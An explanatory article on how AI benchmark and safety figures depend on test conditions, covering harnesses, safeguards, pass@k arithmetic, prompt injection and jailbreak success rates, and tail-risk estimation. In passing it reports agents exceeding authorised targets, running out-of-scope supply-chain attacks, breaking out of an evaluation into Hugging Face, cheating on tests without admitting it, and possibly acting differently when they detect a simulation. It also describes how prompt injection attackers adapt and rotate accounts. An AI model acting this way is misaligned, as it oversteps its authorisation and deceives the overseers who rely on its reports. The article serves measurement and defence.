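# Reporting AI risk and capability figures when deployment differs from the test conditions

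## What a reported figure depends on

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and the foundation that runs ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, published two scores for it, 62.7% and 99.9%. The model and the games were the same. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the lower score came from a plain interface that carried forward only the notes the model saved, and the higher score came from software that also preserved the model's reasoning between requests.

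Much of what the public hears about the abilities and dangers of AI systems comes from test figures. Developers publish benchmark scores, government institutes publish the share of simulated attacks that a model completes, and researchers estimate the length of task a model can finish on its own. Each figure comes from testing a model in one particular way, but the people who later use or misuse the model may run it quite differently.

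The *headline figure* is the single number people usually quote for a test result. For Astra on ARC-AGI-3 it was 99.9%, the score OpenAI put in its launch announcement. The *test conditions* are everything besides the model that the testers fixed for the test: the number of attempts, the computing budget, the software around the model (the harness), the tools, the settings, the safeguards and the scoring. A *configuration* is one exact combination of model, harness, tools, settings and safeguards, whether in a test or in a product in use.

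The *harness*, which many papers call a scaffold, is the software around a model that supplies prompts, tools, memory, retries and control logic. A language model only returns text. The harness turns that text into actions, such as running a command, and passes the results back so the model can work through a task with many steps. *Elicitation* is the work testers do to draw out what a model can do or might do, for instance by writing better prompts or building a harness that suits it.

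*Safeguards* are the classifiers, filters, monitors and blocks that a company places around a model in a product. They do not include refusals that the developer has trained into the model, so the model may still decline a task after testers switch off every classifier. A *threat model* states who might cause harm, with what skill, resources and access. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra describes protections against harmful cyber actions that arise from misuse by people or from misalignment, in which the model does harm that nobody asked for. These need different tests. Testers study misuse by playing a skilled person who wants harmful help, and misalignment by setting a legitimate task and watching whether the model oversteps it.

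### The score as a function of model and conditions

Write s(m, c) for the average score that model m would reach under conditions c if testers could repeat the test without end. A published figure is an estimate of s(m, c_test). Somebody who has to decide whether to deploy the model, or how to defend against it, wants s(m, c_use). The error in carrying the figure over has two parts:

reported figure − s(m, c_use) = [reported figure − s(m, c_test)] + [s(m, c_test) − s(m, c_use)]

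The first bracket is random sampling error, which shrinks as testers add runs. A run is one complete try at a task by a model in its harness. The second bracket is the gap between test conditions and deployment. Adding runs does not shrink this gap, and an ordinary margin of error does not cover it. Readers also cannot correct for it with a fixed allowance per condition, because conditions interact. For example, raising Astra's reasoning effort from low to maximum added 45 percentage points in ARC Prize's plain harness and less than one point in the other harness.

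Users and attackers can change most of what the testers held fixed. The effect sizes below for harnesses, settings and hosting companies come from an analysis by Epoch AI, a research organisation, as reported in The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*.

- The number of attempts. Someone who fails can try again, at a price, and an attacker may need to succeed only once.
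- The token budget, which is the maximum amount of text, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words), that a model may read and write during one run. The UK government's AI Security Institute, AISI, found that raising the usual caps changed the measured capability and also how fast the best models appeared to improve.
- The harness and tools. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software bugs, a change of harness alone moved GPT-5 by up to 11 percentage points and the model Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15.
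- Settings and prompts. The same model scored between 74% and 80% on GPQA-Diamond, an established question benchmark, depending on the configuration. Popular testing libraries word the prompts differently and start from different temperatures, the setting that governs how random the answers are.
- The company that hosts the model. GLM-4.6, a model that many firms offer, reached around 80% on GPQA-Diamond through some of them and less than 40% through others. Epoch AI traced such gaps to faults like truncated answers and token limits below the advertised ones.
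- The safeguards. An attacker may find a way round them, and a company may relax them for customers it trusts. Before the launch OpenAI planned to open Astra's advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers first.
- Human help. An agent in a test often works alone, while a real user can steer it.

Scoring is the one condition that users don't change, but they have their own standard of success, which may be stricter than the benchmark's.

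Some of these conditions differ between customers, so one product can have several configurations at once. For example, OpenAI trained Astra so that the company can make it refuse more readily for users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. A single figure for "GPT-6 Astra" therefore describes at most one of the configurations that people use under that name.

### Three claims and the conditions they need

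The right test conditions depend on what the testers want to show. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026), a guide for outside testers, distinguishes three claims.

A reported figure may measure capability under strong elicitation, meaning whether the system can do tasks of a given type when the setup brings out its best credible performance. Testers should use the best harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use. A genuine success shows that the system can do the task, but a failure may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough or stopped too soon. If the score is still rising at the largest budget tried, OpenAI asks testers to report it as a lower bound. Testers usually want safeguards off because a blocked request does not show whether the model could have carried it out.

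In a controlled comparison, the claim is that system A outperforms system B under a shared setup. Testers hold the tasks, scoring and budget fixed, and use either one common harness or a small set of harnesses chosen beforehand. A setup that lowers both scores does little harm, because the claim concerns the difference between them, s(A, c) − s(B, c). METR, a research organisation that estimates the length of task AI agents can complete, works this way. OpenAI cites METR's retesting of models when it enlarged its task suite and moved to new testing software. A common harness can still favour one system. If it lacks a feature that A depends on and B does not, A will look worse than it would in a setup that suited both, so a ranking also holds only for the conditions that produced it.

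The remaining claim is safeguard robustness, that a system's protections are sufficient against a given kind of attack. For this claim, the safeguards must be on, in a stated configuration, and testers must mount the strongest credible attack that the threat model allows. When AISI tested GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, its experts found a universal jailbreak (one attack pattern that works across many requests) and built a custom harness to apply it. By OpenAI's reasoning, if they had tried only simple prompts, the result could have supported only a claim about resistance to simple prompting. Testers who use far more resources than any attacker in the threat model would have will instead overstate how likely or severe the problem is.

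A figure that is sound for one of these claims can therefore mislead when used for another. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the comparison that spread after the launch, which TNW had itself printed, set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The 99.9% is fair evidence of what Astra can do in a suitable harness, but Sol's 7.8% came from the plain harness, and the like-for-like figure for Astra is 62.7%. That is still a very large improvement, but the 92-point difference in the original comparison also includes the effect of changing the harness.

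People disagree about which test conditions the headline figure should reflect. ARC Prize defends its plain harness by arguing that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games through a minimal interface, and that every provider's model gets the same one. OpenAI would prefer that evaluators compare models with the settings its products use. OpenAI benefits from this approach because those settings raise its scores, but its argument is good when the question is what customers will get. ARC Prize now publishes both results with labels, which seems sensible.

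The playbook does not cover claims about propensity, meaning how often a model does harmful things unprompted. OpenAI says more work is needed on how harness choices affect propensity tests. This is a considerable gap, because some of the most alarming figures of 2026 measure propensity.

### Errors in both directions

Test figures can err in either direction, so a reader cannot treat them all as floors or all as worst cases.

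A reported figure can understate what a deployed system can do. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the benchmark's public games with the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record as it grew. The score rose to 38.3% with two settings that OpenAI already used in ChatGPT and in its coding product Codex, one to keep the reasoning and one to summarise long histories. OpenAI ran these tests itself, but they show fairly clearly that customers had a more capable system than the official score suggested.

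A figure can also overstate safety. At Astra's launch, OpenAI described a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when it faces a difficult or impossible task. Sol, without production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none. Six days later, OpenAI added to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Later that month, AISI published results from its own simulation, with Astra's cyber classifiers switched off. Astra completed a supply-chain attack (an attack through software that others rely on) outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs, and Sol did so in 6.3%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

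These two tests used different tasks, so the 29.2% does not refute the 0%, but it does show that 0% is not a general property of the model. The two models also ranked in opposite orders on the two tests. AISI says the main weakness of its figure is that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

Lastly, a product's risk can look larger than it is when testers turn its safeguards off. In December 2026 AISI reported on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The abstract of AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the institute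 had disabled the cyber safeguards and that the results do not reflect public deployment. OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the product has stricter protections, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. Runs without those protections cannot show how much they would lower the success rate.

Other conditions in the same test could have raised or lowered the figure. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several that made the task easier than a real intrusion. No security team watched the network, for example, and a configuration error let the models reach internal services that AISI had meant to keep behind other machines. But AISI also noted that a better harness, a bigger budget or a human guiding the agent could improve the results. Whether the figure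 is too high or too low therefore depends on the claim it is used to support. It may well be too low as a measure of what the bare model can do, but it is probably much too high as a forecast of what a customer could do with the public product against a defended company. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned against reading it as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

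A test without safeguards can be realistic. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal cybersecurity evaluation and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. Based on retrospective testing, OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its products at the time would have prevented this. If so, the agents did the damage in an internal configuration without those safeguards, and the relevant figure for that configuration is one measured with safeguards off.

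### Sampling error and tests that measure the wrong thing

Two other problems, which need different remedies, can make a figure unreliable. One is random sampling error, which arises because a model may succeed in one run and fail in the next under identical conditions. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview completed an earlier AISI network simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of about 11% to 60% for the underlying success rate. Thirty successes in 100 attempts would narrow the interval to between 22% and 40%. AISI has released a tool that automatically continues testing where the uncertainty is high and stops where the estimate is precise enough. More runs make the estimate of s(m, c_test) more precise, but they don't show what would happen with another harness or ten times the budget.

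In practice people confuse statistical noise with the effects of changing the model or the harness. TNW reports that after journalists noticed OpenAI had altered several of Astra's published scores, the company said most evaluations carry noise of a few percentage points depending on the checkpoint, the harness and the run. Only the variation between runs is statistical noise. A checkpoint is a saved version of the model, so changing it changes m, while changing the harness changes c, and averaging over more runs won't remove either effect.

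The other problem is that a test may not measure what it is meant to measure, even when its conditions match real use exactly. IQuest-Coder, a fairly small coding model, beat much larger ones on SWE-bench because the test environment contained each software project's full history, including later corrections, and the model read the solutions there. The Decoder, which describes the case, also mentions a review of 445 benchmark papers that found flaws in definitions, task selection or statistics in nearly all of them. Shortcuts like IQuest-Coder's are common among strong models. AISI reports that every model it has checked for such cheating attempted it, and that the models did not reliably admit it when asked. Faulty tests can also lower a score, for example when a missing file makes a task impossible. In either case, the testers have to repair the task or discard the run, because a more realistic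 harness or more repetitions would not make a copied solution better evidence of skill.

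## How repeated attempts change a success rate

The number of attempts is usually the easiest test condition for a user to change, since trying again may only require rerunning a script. Its effect is also one of the few that people can sometimes calculate without a new test. The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and that every case is equally hard, but published results depart from both assumptions.

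### Independent attempts

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, whatever happened on the earlier ones. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the probability of at least one success is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Capability researchers call the chance of at least one success in k attempts pass@k, and security testers report it as an attack success rate for k attempts. An attack with a success probability p of 1% per attempt has a 9.6% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts, 39.5% in 50 and 98% in 392. The risk grows almost in proportion to k while k × p is well below one, then levels off as it nears 100%.

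Pass@k suits someone who needs only one success and can recognise it, such as a programmer whose tests show which of ten candidate fixes works, or an attacker reading a chatbot's replies. A business that needs the model to get all k jobs right is better served by pass^k, which falls as k grows.

Testers don't know p, so they run n attempts and count the c successes. They could put c/n into the formula, but the result would on average be too low. The curve 1 − (1 − p)^k rises steeply at first and then flattens, so an unluckily low c/n pulls the estimate down by more than an equally lucky one pushes it up. An unbiased estimate comes from asking how someone would have fared who made only k of the n attempts:

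estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the fraction is the share of possible sets of k attempts that contain only failures. Each set is a fair sample of k independent attempts, so averaging over all the sets gives an estimate that is correct on average.

Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at AISI's network simulation. There are 252 ways to choose five of those ten attempts, and 21 of them contain no success, so the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 92%. Putting 30% into the simple formula gives 83%. Both estimates are imprecise, since the interval of 11% to 60% for p puts pass@5 anywhere between 44% and 99%. The first method also requires n to be at least as large as k, so estimating pass@100 from ten attempts would require assumptions about the attempts the testers didn't make.

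### Cases that differ in difficulty

A published rate is usually an average over many cases, such as harmful requests, coding problems or simulated workplaces, and some cases are much easier than others. The correct figure for k attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k over the cases, where p is each case's own success rate on a single attempt. Readers often have only the average p, and using it in the formula overstates the average risk.

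The overstatement follows from the shape of the curve, which is concave. With ten attempts, raising p from 0 to 10% lifts the risk from 0 to 65%, while raising p from 50% to 60% adds less than a tenth of a percentage point. Easy cases therefore add little beyond a certain point, and they can't make up for hard cases that stay near zero. The single-attempt rate errs the other way, because a second try never lowers the chance of at least one success. This gives a range:

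average p ≤ average risk over k attempts ≤ 1 − (1 − average p)^k

In an invented example, an attacker tries 100 scenarios. Each attempt has a 50% chance of success in 10 of them and a 0.1% chance in the other 90. The average success rate for a single attempt is 5.1%.

| Attempts per scenario | 10 weak scenarios | 90 strong scenarios | All 100 scenarios | Formula with the average p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
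| 1 | 50% | 0.1% | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 1.0% | 10.9% | 40.7% |
| 100 | 100% | 9.5% | 18.6% | 99.5% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 63.2% | 66.9% | 100% |

At 100 attempts, the true average success rate is 18.6%. This is more than three times the single-attempt rate but far below the near certainty that the formula gives. After ten attempts, nearly all the weak scenarios have had at least one success, and in those that remain the next attempt has only about a 0.1% chance of succeeding. Failures indicate how hard a case is, but the formula ignores this. Testers who have the results for each case can avoid the problem by applying the unbiased estimator to each case separately and then averaging.

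The spread of success probabilities across requests can change while the average stays the same. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, showed this on two older open models, Llama 2 7B and 13B. They gave the models 100 harmful requests under 49 combinations of sampling settings and drew 49 answers for each combination. The average single-attempt success rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts rose as the answers became more random. More randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it for others from almost zero to slightly above zero, and a small chance adds up over 49 attempts.

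### Why the growth can be slow

In the two-group example, the risk rises in two steps, one for each group. Real collections of cases tend to have many different probabilities, including a long tail close to zero, so the average risk climbs slowly over a very wide range of k.

After k attempts, a case has probably held out only if its p is below roughly 1/k. The share of cases still unbroken therefore tracks the share with p below 1/k. Suppose that near zero the share of cases with p below x is about A × x^b, for some constants A and b. For large k the unbroken share is then approximately

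A × Γ(1 + b) × k^(−b)

where Γ is the gamma function, here just another constant. This is a power law. If all cases had the same p, a fixed number of extra attempts would halve the unbroken share each time. Under a power law the attacker has to multiply the number of attempts, and with b = 0.3 each halving takes about ten times as many.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) reports this pattern for both mathematics problems and jailbreak prompts, which are designed to make a model comply with a request it should refuse. For each problem or prompt, the failure measure fell exponentially with k, as the independence formula implies, but the average over all of them followed a power law. One model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, lacked the long tail of near-zero probabilities, and its average did not follow a power law, which is good evidence for the explanation. *Escaping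 Alignment* (2026) disputes that measured jailbreak curves follow a clean power law, and attributes the faster growth others had seen at large k to the limited size of their datasets.

Measured success rates are hard to extrapolate to more attempts. If an attack fails 200 times in a row against one scenario, its per-attempt success rate p could be zero or as high as 1.5%, at the usual 95% confidence. At 1.5%, the attack will probably succeed within the next 50 attempts, whereas at zero it never will. The measured curve up to k = 200 is consistent with both.

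### Published rates for one attempt and for many

Anthropic publishes some of the most detailed figures of this kind, mostly for *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that an agent reads for its user, such as an email or a web page. Several of these tests use Shade, an automated tool from the security firm Gray Swan that refines its attacks based on earlier results.

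Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) reports how often attacks succeeded when the model used a graphical interface with extended thinking on. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 200 attempts produced at least one success for 78.6% of the attacker's goals. With safeguards, the rates were 9.7% and 57.1%. In a coding environment, the success rate against the same model was 0% after one attempt and after 200, with or without safeguards.

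If attempts were independent and each had the same 17.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would reach 98% after only 20 attempts. Yet more than a fifth of the goals were still unmet after 200. The percentages are consistent with success in 11 of 14 scenarios without safeguards and 8 of 14 with them, and Anthropic reports using 14 scenarios in the equivalent test of a later model. If this test also used 14, the 95% Wilson interval for 11 of 14 runs from about 52% to 92%. Testers would need more scenarios to narrow it, because more attempts per scenario would hardly help.

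The card for Claude Opus 5 (2026) shows the effect of unequal probabilities most clearly. Anthropic now reports both the share of all attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success. On the graphical interface, without safeguards and with thinking on, 0.54% of 2,800 attempts succeeded. All 15 or so successes came from one scenario, while the other 13 had none in 200 attempts each. In coding, the attempt-level rate was almost the same, 0.56%, but the successes were spread over 13 of 40 scenarios. The attempt-level rates alone would make the two settings look equally risky, although attacks succeeded at least once in about 7% of graphical-interface scenarios and 33% of coding scenarios.

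The table compares the formula with these figures and with results from Gray Swan's benchmark of indirect prompt injections, which reuses attacks that people had found earlier. For the Opus 5 interface and coding tests, the single-attempt column gives the average over all 200 attempts.

| Model and test, without added safeguards unless stated | Attempts | Single-attempt rate | Measured rate for all attempts | Independence formula |
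|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 200 | 17.8% | 78.6% | over 99.9% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, safeguards on | 200 | 9.7% | 57.1% | over 99.9% |
| Opus 5, graphical interface | 200 | 0.54% | 7.1% | 66% |
| Opus 5, coding | 200 | 0.56% | 32.5% | 67% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan benchmark (public service) | 15 | 3.1% | 20.0% | 38% |

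Every measured rate lies between the single-attempt rate and the formula's prediction. For Opus 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, the measured rate is close to the prediction, and rounding could account for much of the gap, since a true single-attempt rate of 0.15% would give 2.2%. The formula is fairly accurate there because k × p is so low that attacks on even the average scenario are far from certain to succeed. An older result for Opus 4.5 shows the formula becoming less accurate as k grows. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that Gray Swan measured 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred, where the formula gives 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred. Anthropic later reported that it and Gray Swan had corrected grading errors in the benchmark, and Anthropic stopped including attacks by the users themselves. After these changes,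 Opus 4.5's rate for a hundred attempts was 16.5% instead of 63%.

Much of the difference between 0% in coding and 78.6% on the graphical interface is probably due to the attacker. Anthropic ran separate tests, and it had commissioned a stronger attacker for the graphical interface because the earlier one no longer succeeded there against Opus 4.5 with extended thinking. That earlier attacker also had a 0% success rate on the graphical interface against Opus 4.6 with extended thinking. VentureBeat, however, described the contrast as the same attack moved from one environment to the other. The 0% in coding may not last either. In the Opus 5 card, a later version of Shade succeeded against Opus 4.8, a newer model than 4.6, in 23 of 40 coding scenarios.

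Anthropic expects real attacks on the graphical interface to succeed less often than in its test, because the test attacker was optimised against Claude and the model always came across the planted instructions. That seems right for a typical attacker, but this reasoning doesn't show how much lower the rate would be.

### Attackers who learn

Heterogeneous cases pull the measured curve below the formula. An attacker who learns from failure pushes it up. Write p₁ for the chance that the first attempt works, p₂ for the chance that the second works if the first has failed, and so on. Then

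risk over k attempts = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₖ)

If an attack's chance of success starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point after each failure, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 43%, compared with 9.6% if it stays at 1%. Adaptation and differences between scenarios can both affect the results of one test. Shade adapts, but its success rates for Opus 4.6 on the graphical interface were still lower than the formula gives, so the differences between scenarios must have outweighed any gain from adapting in that test.

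*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows the learning more directly, through a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The organisers wrote 41 scenarios in which an agent used tools, wrote code or operated a computer. Participants controlled one piece of the content the agent would read, and saw anonymised model names. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out a specified harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in its final answer. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

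Participants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios (35%) in the main rounds, even though only 0.5% of their attempts succeeded. They made about 12,000 attempts, an average of some 324 per scenario. If the attempts had been spread evenly and each had the same independent 0.5% chance of success, participants would have broken about 80% of the scenarios. Some scenarios were evidently much harder to break than others, although participants also chose where to spend their effort, which could explain part of the gap.

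Successes against most models accumulated fairly steadily, but against several they came faster between about 4,000 and 9,000 attempts. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that participants were reusing a strategy they had found to work. One family of nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. When the organisers reran successful attacks on the models they had originally succeeded against, at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. So for an attacker who already has a working attack against Opus 4.5, the relevant p is probably nearer 50% than 0.5%.

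The competition gave attackers more knowledge than they would normally have, including the full conversation so far and the exact action to aim for, but allowed them only a single turn. Its organisers present the rates as an upper bound on vulnerability within one turn, and say the rates don't measure how often attacks happen in the world.

An attacker can also adapt over a longer conversation, by rephrasing a refused request or approaching it gradually. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models for Cisco, without product filters. They gave each model 2,006 single prompts. They also ran 6,986 attacks, about 466 per model on average, in which the attacker could respond to the model's replies. The success rate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.19% with single prompts and 11.16% over several turns, and for GPT-5.4 it was 2.74% and 24.68%. The two models looked similar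 on single prompts, but GPT-5.4's rate was more than twice as high over several turns.

The single-turn and multi-turn tests used different attacks, so the multi-turn rate in each pair can't be read as the single-turn rate after a few more tries. All three of Amazon's Nova models had lower rates in the multi-turn test, and Nova Lite's fell by almost 35 percentage points. No rate could have fallen if the multi-turn test had only added more tries to the same attacks. The Cisco figures therefore support the claim that single-prompt results are a poor guide to how a model ranks under sustained pressure, but they don't show how much the extra turns contributed.

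### What limits the number of attempts

In Anthropic's tests, the attacker can use all its attempts no matter how often it fails. Outside a test, a company can limit how many requests a customer sends, notice a run of suspicious ones and close the account. Anthropic calls its attacker model deliberately permissive, partly because repeated attempts make a real attacker more likely to be detected.

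The effect of bans is easy to work out in a simple case. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure leads to a ban with probability d. The attacker either succeeds at once, or fails without a ban and is back at the start. The chance of ever succeeding is therefore

p / (p + d − p × d)

With p = 1% and no bans, an attacker who keeps trying is sure to succeed eventually. If each failure has a 5% chance of triggering an account ban, the attacker's chance of success falls to 17%, and even a 1% chance of a ban cuts it to about half. Good detection can therefore reduce risk more than a modest improvement in the model's own resistance, but only if banned attackers can't return with new accounts. At the 5% ban rate, an attacker who uses five accounts in turn has a 60% chance of succeeding.

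Rate limits mostly delay an attacker. At ten attempts a day, 200 attempts take 20 days, which may give the company time to notice but won't stop someone willing to wait. Neither rate limits nor monitoring by the company applies to an open-weight model that the attacker runs on private hardware.

Attackers can also practise on one model before attacking another, and those attempts never appear in the target company's records. In the competition, attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while none of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5.

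A prompt injection attacker may not need an account with the AI company. Someone who plants instructions on a popular web page gets another attempt each time an agent reads it, and each of those agents may be working for a different customer. The number of attempts then depends on the page's traffic, and per-user limits do little to cap it. Harmful behaviour can also arise without an attacker when many users send different queries, and the number of opportunities for it likewise depends on total traffic, which per-user limits do little to cap.

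### What has to match before two rates are comparable

Two attack success rates can be compared directly only if "attempt" means the same thing in both. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published study that reported 89% for its own attack method and 31% for an established rival on the same Llama 2 model. The new method produced 392 answers to each request, from which a scoring model picked the most promising, while the rival got one answer. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving the rival 392 tries as well. They also found that repeating plain requests 50 times, with no attack method, succeeded for 83% of requests on a Llama 2 model that another study had called one of the safest. The best of 17 attack methods in that study had reached 88% with about 50 tries, although the two teams used different automatic judges.

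The denominator matters as much as the number of tries. In the prompt injection competition, participants could see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging. They mostly submitted attacks that already looked promising, so 12.8% of submissions succeeded, compared with 3.2% of all attempts. The organisers also removed exact duplicates, so each attempt in their data is a new text, whereas the pass@k formula describes sending the same text repeatedly. Cisco calculated its published rates per attack, not per conversation. Its conversations averaged nearly five attacks each, so the share of conversations with at least one success was probably higher than those rates.

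A success rate can be per attempt even when a test allows many attempts. Anthropic's earlier post on browser agents describes a test in which an attacker gets 100 attempts per environment, and reports a 1.4% attack success rate against Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards. That rate is the share of individual attacks encountered by the model that succeeded. The chance that at least one of the 100 attempts succeeds in a given environment could be anywhere from 1.4%, if the successes were all in a few environments, to about 76%, if every environment were equally vulnerable.

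The success rate also depends on when the attacker stops. Promptfoo's *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers*, from a company that sells testing software, notes that many attack methods stop at the first success. In the two-group example above, suppose the attacker stops work on each scenario at the first success or after 200 failed attempts. Then 0.16% of all attempts would succeed, compared with 5.1% if the attacker tried each scenario once, because almost all the attempts would go to the hard scenarios. Promptfoo recommends reporting the median and 95th percentile of attempts needed for a success, along with the cost.

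An agent that can resubmit its answer within a run gets several tries, which testers may count as one attempt. If the scoring is unreliable, false positives also accumulate over repeated attempts, just as real successes do. A judge that wrongly passes 0.5% of failed attacks, with independent errors, would report at least one success in 63% of cases after 200 attempts, even if every attack failed.

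Success rates measured over different numbers of attempts can show which model is more resistant if the model that faced fewer attempts has the higher rate. On the Gray Swan benchmark, attacks succeeded 3.1% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol with a single attempt and 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 within 15 attempts. More attempts could not have lowered Sol's rate, so Opus 5 was more resistant to those attacks.

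## Predicting rare failures across deployment traffic from a small test

Rare failures can occur in ordinary traffic even if nobody sends the same query twice. A test may contain a thousand queries, while the most popular chatbots receive billions a day. Testers therefore have to estimate how often a failure will happen in use when they may never have seen it in the test.

### What a clean test rules out

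Suppose testers draw n queries at random from the traffic they expect, sample one answer to each, and find no failures. If the average failure probability per query is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a test of n trials finds no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, where the 3 is −log 0.05, or 2.996 (natural logarithm). After 1,000 trials without a failure, the bound is 0.3%, and at that rate a million queries would produce about 3,000 failures. The same test is consistent with no failures. To lower the bound to one expected failure per million queries, testers would need about three million trials without a failure. Even that rate may be too high for the worst harms. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model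 Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) points out that a service with a million queries a day would then average one harmful output every day.

This bound holds even if some queries are harder than others, because each trial draws a fresh query and p is the average failure probability over all queries. The formula for repeated attempts on the same cases fails under those conditions. The bound also requires independent trials, since a thousand rewordings of ten queries carry much less information than a thousand separate queries. If the grader catches only half of the failures, the bound doubles to about 6/n.

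### Elicitation probabilities

Recording each answer only as safe or harmful doesn't show how likely the query is to produce a harmful answer. Of two queries that got safe answers, one might give a harmful one once in fifty samples and the other once in a trillion. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a paper largely from Anthropic, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this difference to predict failures that the test never produced. They measure each query's *elicitation probability*, the probability that a single sampled answer shows a specified behaviour.

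From these probabilities they define three measures of risk for a deployment of n queries:

- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%.
- Aggregate risk is the chance that at least one of the n queries, each answered once, produces the behaviour. It equals 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

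The measures can differ widely for the same model. If each of a million queries had an elicitation probability of one in a million, the worst-query risk would be 0.0001% and the behaviour frequency at a 50% threshold would be zero, but the aggregate risk would be 63%.

Sampling many answers and counting the harmful ones gives an estimate of an elicitation probability, but a small probability requires a very large number of samples. For most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues instead computed the probability of one exact harmful text, or of a key word within it. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so a single pass gives the probability of each token in the text, and multiplying them gives the probability of the whole text. This takes little compute even for tiny probabilities, but it misses every other wording of the same harmful answer.

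Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, a standard statistical technique, to reduce the number of samples needed. They alter the model's internal activations to make an unsafe version, sample answers from that version, and weight each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to write it. For example, if the unsafe version gives a harmful answer half the time, and is 5,000 times more likely than the original to write each of those answers, the estimate for the original is 0.5/5,000, or 0.01%. On five open models, the method matched brute-force estimates with a tenth to a twentieth of the samples. It needs access to the model's internals, which most outside testers of commercial models don't have. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) proposes a way to estimate rare behaviours without that access.

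### Extending the tail

The queries with the highest elicitation probabilities usually account for most of the risk, but a small test contains few of them. A 1,000-query test gives a fair idea of the elicitation probability that one query in 100 reaches, and a rough idea for one in 1,000. To estimate it for one in a million, Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the test results.

1. Convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p). The score rises with p but has no upper or lower limit. A probability of 0.0001% has a score of −2.63, 0.01% has −2.22, and 50% has 0.37.
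2. Take the ten highest scores and estimate what share S of all queries would score at least as high as each. In a 1,000-query test, the highest score stands for about one query in 1,000 and the tenth highest for about one in 100.
3. Fit a straight line to these ten points by least squares, log S = a × score + b. The slope a is negative, because higher scores are rarer.
4. Extend the line. Let Q be the score that one query in n reaches, so that S = 1/n.
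5. Convert Q back into a probability, e^(−e^(−Q)).

For the fourth step, the line gives

log(1/n) = aQ + b

and since log(1/n) = −log n,

Q = −(log n + b)/a

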